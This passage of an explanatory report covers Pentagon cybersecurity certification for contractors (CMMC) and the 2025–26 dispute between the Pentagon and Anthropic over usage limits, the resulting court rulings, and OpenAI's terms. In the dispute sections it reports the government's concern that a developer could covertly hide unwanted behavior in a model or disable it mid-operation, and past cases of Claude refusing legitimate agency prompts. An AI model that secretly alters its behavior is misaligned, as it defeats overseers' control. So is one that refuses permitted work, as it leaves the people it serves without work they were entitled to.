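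Early evaluations under the Common Criteria still required extensive documentation, and products that passed resisted attackers no better than other products did. The participating governments later moved to narrower specifications with set tests. In 2014 the American scheme stopped evaluating operating systems as a whole, after concluding that the security benefit did not justify the cost.

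## Cybersecurity certification for defense contractors, 2010 to 2026

The Orange Book rated computers that the Pentagon might buy. In the 2010s the Pentagon turned its attention to the computers its suppliers already owned, which held drawings, test results and other sensitive information. It had about 200,000 suppliers, roughly three quarters of them small businesses. Some made a single part for a larger contractor and never dealt with the Pentagon directly.

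### From an executive order to a condition of sale

In November 2010 President Obama signed an executive order on *controlled unclassified information*, or CUI. This is information that isn't classified but that agencies must or may protect under a law, regulation or government-wide policy, such as a technical drawing of a missile part. The order told agencies to replace their separate labels and handling rules with a single system, and it placed no duties on companies.

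Contractors' security duties came later, through contracts. In 2015 the standards institute NIST published security requirements for controlled unclassified information (CUI) on computers outside the government. The version defense contractors now use has 110 requirements, including rules on who can log in and how a company responds to an attack. A Defense Department contract clause, usually called 7012, gave suppliers until the end of 2017 to meet the NIST requirements. Suppliers also had to report cyber incidents and impose the same terms on subcontractors who handled the information, an arrangement known as flow-down.

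A company accepted these requirements by signing the contract, and usually nobody checked whether it met them. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) describes a 2019 audit of nine contractors, which found that they lacked many of the required controls, including some of the most basic. Nine companies are too few to give a reliable failure rate for the whole industry, but the audit showed that a signed contract was weak evidence of security.

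Congress told the Department of Defense to create a consistent cybersecurity framework for its suppliers, and in 2020 the department introduced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Most of the controls were already compulsory, so the main change was that someone would examine a supplier's security before the supplier won a contract.

### Who assesses what

The first version had five levels and would have required outside audits of more than 221,000 suppliers. After companies and some agencies objected, the department cut the levels to three in 2021 and reduced the number of suppliers needing an audit to about 78,000.

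| Level | Information the supplier handles | Requirements | Assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Non-public contract information | 15 | The supplier assesses itself every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The supplier or an outside assessor, depending on the information, every three years |
| 3 | CUI that needs extra protection | The same 110, plus 24 more | A Defense Department team, every three years |

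At Levels 2 and 3 the supplier must also confirm each year that it still complies. According to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, the office that needs the product chooses a level based on the information involved, and the contracting officer puts that level in the invitation to bid. A bidder must have reached it by the time of the award. CMMC therefore sets a minimum, and a firm that exceeds it gets no extra credit. Contracts solely for off-the-shelf products are exempt.

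The outside assessors are private companies, and the supplier pays them. The assessors need authorization from another private body, the Cyber AB, which works for the department under a no-cost contract.

The department needed two sets of regulations to put the program into effect. It proposed the first in December 2023 and completed it in October 2024. The second, which created the contract clause, appeared in the Federal Register (2025) on September 10, 2025, and took effect two months later.

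The department planned to introduce the requirements in four annual phases. The requirements are divided into levels according to how much security a supplier needs. From November 10, 2025, new contracts could require self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. Outside assessments at Level 2 would follow on November 10, 2026, and Level 3 assessments a year later. The clause would be in full use in 2028.

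### What the department counted as a cost

In the 2024 regulation, the department estimated that an outside assessment at Level 2 would cost a small firm nearly $105,000 and a larger one about $118,000 over a three-year cycle, including the annual confirmations. Its estimates for a Level 2 self-assessment were about $37,000 and $49,000. By these estimates, a larger firm with a hundred times the sales of a small one would pay only about 13% more for an outside assessment.

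None of these figures includes the cost of installing the controls, because the department reasoned that contractors had already agreed to the 110 requirements under the 7012 clause and should have met them by the end of 2017. It did count engineering costs at Level 3, where the 24 extra requirements were new. It expected a small firm to spend $2.7 million initially and $490,000 in recurring costs, and a larger firm to spend $21.1 million initially and $4.1 million in recurring costs.

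The argument is fair to contractors who complied on time, because rivals who ignored the clause could bid lower. It is much less useful for predicting how suppliers will behave. A machine shop considering its first defense order has made no earlier promise, and it has to compare the whole cost with the profit it expects. A firm that neglected its old duties has to make the same comparison when it decides whether to pay for them now or leave defense work.

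The federal Small Business Administration (SBA) estimated in July 2026 that total compliance costs could reach $593,800 for a small firm that needed an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that could assess itself. The SBA didn't explain in its announcement how it arrived at either total, but both are far too high to cover assessments alone. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, told a House subcommittee he had been quoted just under $200,000, or almost $40,000 per person, for preparation, an outside assessment and any repairs needed to pass.

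### Who can pass the cost on

When officials introduced the program, they said security would be an allowable cost, meaning a contractor could include a reasonable amount in its overhead. As with research spending, the amount a contractor recovers depends on how much of its work is on cost-type contracts. A larger contractor with 80% of its work on such contracts recovers about $94,000 of a $118,000 assessment.

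A small supplier with fixed-price orders has to recover the cost of certification by charging more. Suppose a machine shop sells $1.5 million of parts a year to a defense contractor. To recover $105,000 over three years, it would have to raise its prices by 2.3%. If its full cost is closer to the SBA's figure of $593,800, the increase is 13%. A competitor with the same $593,800 cost and ten times the defense sales would need an increase of only 1.3%. When every bidder must be certified, prices will probably rise somewhat and the government will pay part of the cost, but the smallest firms may still be worse off because they have fewer sales over which to spread it.

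Suppliers also have to pay for security before they know whether they will win a contract. Spending on security doesn't raise the price of an existing order, but the new clause generally applied only to new contracts, so suppliers had some chance to quote a higher price first.

In ExecutiveGov, a contractor named Lienert complained that the shortage of assessors let assessors charge premium prices, which customers and taxpayers would eventually pay. He said a practice assessment alone cost $40,000. Large contractors may well pass these costs on, but a small one may go out of business before it can.

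The government has since made it less common for contractors to recover costs through overhead. An executive order of April 30, 2026, made fixed-price contracts the default, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting*. The Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, still considers cost-type contracts appropriate for research and development on major systems, work done mostly by large firms.

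### Penalties for false promises

The government can punish suppliers who promise security and don't provide it. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment can owe up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties. An employee or another private person can sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of any money recovered.

In June 2026 LOGZONE, an Alabama company, agreed to pay $507,144 to settle allegations about two navy contracts. Government assessors had scored it −170 on a scale from −203 to 110, according to Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a timeline by a compliance software vendor. The largest cybersecurity settlement under the act so far came on November 3, when two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million. A whistleblower had sued them, according to Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance*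 (2026).

The allegations against ILC covered claims from January 2018 to October 2024. The companies allegedly had no proper security plans for much of that time and stored sensitive engineering documents with a cloud provider without making sure it met federal standards. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that the government didn't allege that anyone had stolen the data. A contractor can therefore be liable for breaking its security promises even when no theft is alleged.

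These cases add to the evidence of poor compliance, but they are settled allegations against firms that came to investigators' attention, so they can't show how common the problem is. They also suggest that the deterrent is fairly weak for small firms. A company that saved $388,600 by ignoring the controls, and paid a settlement the size of LOGZONE's if caught, would save money on average as long as its chance of being caught was below 77%. Legal fees and lost contracts would lower that threshold, but few small suppliers can expect a government team to inspect them. The case for outside assessment rests largely on this low risk of being caught.

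### The phase that did not start

By March 2026, 103 assessment companies were authorized and 1,074 suppliers had a Level 2 certificate. Assessing 78,000 suppliers every three years would require each company to complete about 250 assessments a year, or one every working day. GAO warned that month that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials replied that they could issue waivers, but GAO thought that frequent waivers could undermine the program, as they had under the Orange Book.

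On July 13, four months before outside assessments were due to be generally required, the department suspended the second and all later phases of CMMC. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* reports that the department said CMMC was "forcing innovative companies out" of defense work. On September 3, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*, it ordered contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessments from current solicitations and existing contracts.

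Phase 2 therefore did not begin on November 10, 2026. Agencies may now require only self-assessments and some inspections by government teams. The 7012 clause and its 110 requirements still apply, and Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* stresses that only the method and timing of certification have changed. By the SBA's figures, the suspension saves a small firm about $205,000 of the $593,800, and the remaining 65% is mostly the cost that the department had declined to count.

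Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, concluded from the 1,100 responses to the department's request for comments that compliance doesn't equal security, because an assessment describes a company at one moment. She also said that CMMC had not dealt with how to protect a manufacturing line from attack. More than half of the respondents wanted the program paused and at least partly reformed. Katie Arrington, who once held Davies' post and led the program in its early days, disagreed, arguing in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this was the wrong moment to loosen the standard.

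Compliance is expensive partly because officials and large contractors often mark a whole package of documents as CUI when only a small part needs protection, and everyone who receives the package must then secure all of it. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a manufacturing firm in Georgia, told the House subcommittee on November 18 that this made it hard to use specialists in work such as heat treatment, because they need the full drawing and many can't meet the security requirements. Officials have little incentive to mark documents carefully because they don't pay for the extra protection. If the department had to reimburse suppliers, it would probably mark fewer drawings.

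A task force set up to reform the program outlined its short- and medium-term steps in October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Lattie told the subcommittee that the task force, too, thought clearer marking could do the most to reduce the number of firms facing these costs. He wanted the department to keep the standard but apply it to less information.

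### Did suppliers leave?

The SBA says that the pressure caused many firms to leave defense work or consider leaving, and some suppliers told Reuters the same about their own plans. Neither the SBA nor the department has published a count of the firms that actually left. Even a count would be hard to interpret, since firms leave defense work for many reasons and the general requirement for outside assessments never started.

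However, in a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, an assessment company, 78% of defense contractors said they already had an outside certificate or were still working towards one. About 22% had delayed or slowed down, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Redspin profits from certification, and a survey of current contractors misses any that have left defense work.

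Many suppliers carried on because their customers still wanted a certificate. Only 23% of the main contractors in the survey were relaxing their demands on subcontractors, and 40% had not decided. In April, one division of the weapons maker L3Harris had told subcontractors handling CUI to send proof of certification by July 30 where the division's own contract required it. Lockheed Martin lets suppliers who report reaching Level 2 skip its separate risk survey. Large contractors have their own reasons to worry about leaks, and they could keep requirements they had set themselves despite the suspension. Through flow-down, they had also become enforcers of the rule, though they pay little of their suppliers' costs.

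### A blueprint for buying AI?

Schoemaker wrote his paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, in May 2024, just after the White House told agencies to put AI risk standards in their contracts. He thought the history of cybersecurity offered a blueprint for this. Federal agencies spend more than $760 billion a year on contracts, suppliers have to meet their terms to get any of that money, and companies often use the practices they adopt for the government in their commercial business too. He notes that NIST's cybersecurity framework has become a de facto standard around the world.

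Schoemaker acknowledged the difficulties. Requirements should match the risk, but the White House guidance treated an AI-controlled sorting arm on an assembly line much like the seeker on a missile. The government also has to decide when to check a supplier rather than trust it. Schoemaker would reserve costly audits for the riskiest systems and use private auditors to make up for the shortage of government experts, with officials making the final decision. He also wanted contracts to require suppliers to report AI incidents, much as defense contractors must report cyberattacks.

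His other concern was training the officials who write and award contracts. The CMMC office hoped that about 113,000 of them would take an introductory online course within a year of the program's start. By September 2025, two months before the start, only 267 had taken it.

The comparison is useful as a list of things that go wrong, but it is weaker evidence that procurement can change an industry. Private companies were free to ignore NIST's framework, so many of those that adopted it may have done so because they found it useful. Where the government did rely on contracts, suppliers signed them but often failed to comply, and the attempt to check them stalled. Awards for AI came to $3.3 billion in 2022, by Schoemaker's figures, or about 0.4% of federal contract spending. A developer with a large commercial business has less reason than a machine shop to put up with an audit, but could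 afford one much more easily, so cost, the objection that did most to stop CMMC, would carry less weight.

### Section 1513

Congress took up the idea in Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. The section directs the Defense Department to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires. The department must weigh the costs of the requirements against their benefits and is encouraged to work with companies and universities, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. *CMMC for AI?* (Ferraro, Growley and colleagues, 2026) explains that the department must then write the framework into its procurement regulations.

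The section is about protecting AI systems from attack, theft and tampering. It would not determine what a model may be used for or how a developer should train it to behave.

A neighbouring provision, section 1512, covers security policy for all the AI used within the department. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* says that the department is to carry out that policy as an extension of existing cybersecurity frameworks. CMMC is the obvious one to extend to suppliers, but section 1513 doesn't by itself require an AI company to get a CMMC certificate. It instructs the department, and a company will have a duty only when the framework appears in its contract. The 2010 order on CUI also bound contractors only through their contracts, and their deadline came about seven years after the order.

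The supplier would probably pay first here too, unless the department offered separate funding. The law firm Freshfields expects that, as with CMMC, many companies will accept terms they don't fully understand, and those that invest early will gain an advantage over their competitors.

The department does not appear to have published the framework by mid-November 2026. Under section 1512, it also owed Congress a review of its AI security by August 31, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. Officials have to design the new requirements while still deciding how much of CMMC to keep.

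The bills for fiscal 2027 would do more about the cost of CMMC. The House version, passed on July 22, 2026, requires a Pentagon briefing on the program's effect on small businesses. The Senate version would create grants of up to $100,000 for small firms and new entrants that need a Level 2 assessment. Total funding would be capped at $50 million, enough for 500 full grants, while about 78,000 suppliers were expected to need an outside assessment. The Senate bill failed a procedural vote on July 14, and neither provision had become law by late August.

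## The Pentagon and Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

Cybersecurity certification required suppliers to add controls, but in its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted the company to remove two restrictions on how the military could use its model. Removing them would have taken almost no engineering work, and Anthropic hardly needed the Pentagon's money. The talks still ended in a ban across the federal government and two lawsuits with opposite rulings.

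### What Anthropic supplied

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million (an average of up to $100 million a year), to bring AI into use across the department. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling.

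The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed and mostly undisputed history of the relationship. The commercial version of Claude had three layers of protection. Anthropic trained the model to follow human values and intentions, ran safeguards that could detect harmful activity and sometimes stop it, and required customers to agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov's monitoring was much more limited. It gave each prompt a risk score, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

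The Pentagon's usage policy was also looser than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Those two prohibitions were only promises in a contract, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the department used the model.

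For a long time the Pentagon did not treat Anthropic's usage restrictions as a security problem. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the company heard only praise from its government customers for Claude's performance.

### From negotiation to ultimatum

The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes a court filing in which Anthropic said the department had insisted in September 2025 on access to Claude for "all lawful uses". The two sides were then discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

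On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all suppliers, ordering officials in a memorandum on AI strategy to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. *When the court said Orwellian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the memorandum's reasoning that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An exception for Anthropic would now have broken this general rule.

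Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks for the Pentagon, exchanged draft contract language by email from December to early March. The emails were polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The public argument was less friendly. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

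Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He also raised the possibility of obtaining Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defense.

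The threats were hard to reconcile, since a designation would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and an order under the Defense Production Act would treat it as essential to national security. They were more consistent as bargaining tactics, because the designation would make refusal expensive and the order would take away the company's ability to refuse.

On February 26 Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the terms.

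### The bans

President Trump announced the first ban in a social media post at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, a little over an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not cooperate.

Hegseth followed with his own post, in which he ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this covered business unrelated to defense. Google, which supplied computing power to Anthropic and also had an agreement with the Pentagon, would have had to choose between them.

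Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The designation excluded the company from national security systems but did not include the earlier ban on unrelated business.

Agencies that had taken no part in the argument about weapons had started complying on the evening of the posts. The GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its government AI service, the Treasury and the State Department ended their use of Claude, and the Department of Homeland Security blocked access at its firewalls. Part of the Energy Department told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Claude.

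On the morning of March 4, Michael sent Amodei another draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach an agreement.

### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon mainly argued that the government, rather than its suppliers, should decide what the military may do. Voters choose the officials who direct the military, and Congress and the courts limit what those officials may do. On this view, a supplier that further limits lawful operations takes over part of that decision without answering to voters. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes this argument on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a group close to the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

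There was also a practical worry. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its restrictions. He also reported that an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the Pentagon's software contractors, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei assured the department that the company had no objection to that use. Still, a contractor who heard such a question might reasonably wonder whether Anthropic would keep supporting its product.

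The concern went beyond contract terms, because a developer also decides in training what its model will refuse to do. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem, but a commander mid-operation may not have time for such a fix. Judge Gregory Katsas, who later ruled for the government, wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

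Finally, Anthropic reached many military systems through other companies. The Pentagon could end its own contract and still find Claude in a contractor's software.

The technical side of this argument became weaker in court. Michael had warned in a four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it, and the government did not contest this. The government argued instead that Anthropic might hide unwanted behavior in a future model. The department tests each new model and decides whether to deploy it, but tests can miss behavior that appears only in unusual circumstances, so the risk is real. The government conceded that the risk is equally real for any other developer's model, and the only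 difference it cited was that it no longer trusted Anthropic.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic told the department that current Claude models were not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. The company was well placed to judge this because it had trained and tested the models. It did not object to particular military operations or to the wide range of intelligence and cyber work that its policy already allowed.

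Anthropic's concern about surveillance was different because better technology would make the problem worse. Amodei argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, officials might buy millions of location records, which may be legal, and have a model combine them into a profile of each person. A promise to obey the law offers little protection against uses the law does not address. Anthropic also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

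Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (quoted in Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). If he was right, the exceptions would not have prevented anything the department wanted to do at the time, and removing them would have done no immediate harm. The disagreement was about borderline cases and later policy. Suppose a model picks targets and an officer has two seconds to approve each one. Under "any lawful use", the government's lawyers decide whether that is acceptable, while under Anthropic's terms, the company could object that the department had broken the contract, if it learned of the use.

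Anthropic's third argument was that the government had punished it for speaking publicly. The Pentagon had recorded no supply chain concern about the company before March 2026. Hegseth raised the possibility only after the dispute reached the press, and the bans came the day after Amodei's public refusal. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The government also kept seeking Anthropic's help. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model.

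The timing does not show whether the department was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of the terms or to its criticism, because both came in the same few weeks. Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract, and he did not ask the company to stay silent. But the government later told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what its contract allowed. If the government really feared this, the ultimatum made little sense, because signing the contract would not have removed that fear.

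### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws at once. Both let the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, but they define the risk differently. Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court on March 9.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | Defense authorization act for fiscal 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
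| The risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions to, or otherwise subvert a national security system | Someone may sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions to, extract data from, or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the government, 2–1, September 25, 2026 |
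| Effect | Designation blocked | Designation in force |

On March 26, the California judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the designation under § 3252 and both social media orders. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by ordinary means. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

Lin read § 3252 as a law against covert acts such as planting malicious code, not against a company openly stating its terms and refusing to change them. She thought that treating such a company as an adversary would remove any real limit on the secretary's power. The law also requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees contained no such discussion.

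The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth by punishing the company without first giving it a chance to respond. Government lawyers conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

Lin may have given too little weight to the problem of subcontractors. She noted that ordinary procurement rules can keep an excluded company out of subcontracts worth more than $45,000, but those rules exempt off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include the standard version of Claude. Michael's memorandum had not mentioned this problem, however, and the problem could not have justified a ban that covered agencies with no role in national security.

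The D.C. Circuit was more willing to defer to the Pentagon from the start. On April 8 it declined to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the military obtained AI during a war. The war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Katsas worried that a model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

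Their ruling in September depended heavily on the words "otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that these words, coming after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", must also refer to hostile acts. The majority read "manipulate" neutrally, as covering any operation or control of a product. In its view the statute "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", a line The Vanguard USA takes from Anthropic's later petition. The statute's list gives each side some support, since sabotage implies bad intent but extracting data need not. Under the majority's reading, it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that the court cited Claude's past refusals, even though Anthropic had resolved them.

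The majority excused the lack of advance notice because the matter was urgent, and thought an earlier reply from Anthropic would have made no difference. It accepted that the company had engaged in protected speech but found "no causal connection" between that speech and the designation. In its view, Hegseth had acted because the negotiations failed.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing, and her dissent disputed whether Anthropic came within the law's definition of a supply chain risk. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that it did, but the summary has probably lost a "not", since that was the majority's view.)

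Each court could be right about its own statute because the two statutes are worded differently. Their findings on retaliation are much harder to reconcile because they concern the same events. The failed negotiations were clearly one cause of the designation and may have been enough by themselves. But the Pentagon's own memorandum gave Anthropic's public statements as a reason, and the majority had to discount it to find no connection between those statements and the designation.

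### What the D.C. ruling means for other suppliers

The two rulings left Anthropic only partly protected. In early September, after Anthropic won in California, Michael said the company was still a supply chain risk to the department and the defense industry, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. The D.C. ruling then upheld the remaining designation. Contractors whose agreements include the relevant clauses may have to find out where they use Claude in government work, report it, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. This places another unfunded requirement on companies that had no part in the dispute. Several trade associations told the California court that their members were having to redesign products they sold to the government.

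The ruling could also affect suppliers outside AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether supply chain risks would include a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection, or a cloud provider that threatened to cut off service over an unpaid bill. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* makes a similar point about domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with what an agency wants to do. The CCIA, a trade association of computer and communications companies, calls the decision troubling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and objects to the uncertainty for contractors.

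A government that depends on a few software companies needs some protection in case one of them withdraws a product at a bad moment. It can get much of that protection by negotiating continuity-of-service terms or keeping a second supplier ready. But a designation under the majority's reading is quicker and costs the government less, so officials have a reason to use it first.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and Catholic theologians supported the request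 a week later. On November 18 the administration urged the court to refuse, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026).

The full court does not appear to have decided by the end of November whether to rehear the case. It rarely grants rehearings, but the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling improve Anthropic's chances. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not many to base a forecast on.

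The government has also restricted DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. Howard and Lerman (2026), in *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence*, see this as a further sign that supply chain powers are becoming an important tool. A foreign supplier is much closer to what Congress had in mind when it wrote § 3252.

### How much the government could take away

The contract itself gave the Pentagon little leverage. Spread evenly over two years, the $200 million ceiling comes to $25 million a quarter, or about 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, when the talks broke down.

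The bans threatened far more of Anthropic's revenue. The company told the California court that, if all of them stood, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and similar customers, and its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". These are the company's own estimates, and it had a strong incentive to make the harm look large. It also said that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it to express doubts about working together. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

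If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, the possible loss was at least 20 times the yearly average under the Pentagon agreement. A 5% chance of losing $2 billion in sales is an expected loss of $100 million, as much as the agreement could bring in each year. A supplier that cared only about profit would probably have accepted the terms, unless it expected to lose customers or staff as a result. Staff may well have mattered, since some people in the industry felt strongly enough to oppose the government openly. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. Anthropic may also have expected the courts to block the widest bans, as Lin did within a month.

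Reuters reports Anthropic's claim that the designation has already cost it billions of dollars in business. The estimate in the court record was a forecast that assumed every restriction would remain, and most did not. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, and the company went public in November. The government cited this growth as evidence that the company's reputation had not suffered. Lin gave the argument little weight because the growth came after she blocked the bans.

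However, the designation that the D.C. Circuit considered stayed in force throughout. Anthropic could evidently survive exclusion from military systems, although it might have grown faster otherwise. Nobody knows whether it could have survived Hegseth's original order, which would have cut it off from every company that also worked for the military, including some that supplied its computing power. That order was the government's strongest threat, but the government could not defend it in court. The order still had some effect before the court acted, because customers and suppliers had to decide what to do while it stood.

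Using this power also hurt the government. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove a model whose capabilities Hegseth had praised, and it never got Anthropic to drop the two restrictions. The Pentagon may have cared more about the effect on other suppliers. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, presumably for other AI developers and defense contractors.

### OpenAI's terms

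OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the bans on Anthropic. It says that it also kept limits. In a statement of principles published on July 8, 2026, the company said its contracts with the department prohibit three uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026):

- mass domestic surveillance
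- directing autonomous weapons systems
- high-stakes automated decisions.

On paper, this list is longer than Anthropic's, so it is puzzling that the Pentagon accepted it after refusing Anthropic's two exceptions and ordering an "any lawful use" term in every contract. OpenAI's limits may only restate what the department thinks law and policy already forbid. If so, the department would give up nothing by accepting them, but they would not protect anyone if the law changed or turned out to have gaps. Or the limits may go further than the law, in which case the Pentagon gave OpenAI much of what it had refused Anthropic. The short descriptions OpenAI has published aren't enough to tell which is true, because that depends on how the contract defines each use and who interprets it.

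In its statement, OpenAI seems to seek a more modest role than Anthropic wanted, saying the role of AI companies is "to help inform those decisions, not make them alone". OpenAI also supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. This partly supports Anthropic's view that existing law is not enough, though OpenAI would leave more of the remedy to Congress.

Amodei was OpenAI's harshest critic. In a February 27 memorandum to his staff, later published by The Information, he called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater" and wrote that much of what they said about it was untrue. A safety layer presumably means a technical safeguard, which could in principle do more than a contractual promise by blocking prohibited requests, but it would have to identify a request's purpose from its wording. An analyst sorting location records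 for a counterterrorism case may type much the same thing as one building a database of ordinary citizens. Amodei's doubts are therefore plausible, but he was writing about a competitor on the day his own company lost the Pentagon's business, so his memorandum is weak evidence of what OpenAI's safeguards do.

Anthropic's restrictions had a similar weakness because the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. Both companies would depend on the department, a contractor or a whistleblower to tell them about a violation. Katsas's fear of a model that refuses to work during an operation also applies to OpenAI, and more strongly if its limits are partly technical. The Pentagon has not designated OpenAI a supply chain risk.

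## Contract clauses for language models, 2025 to 2026

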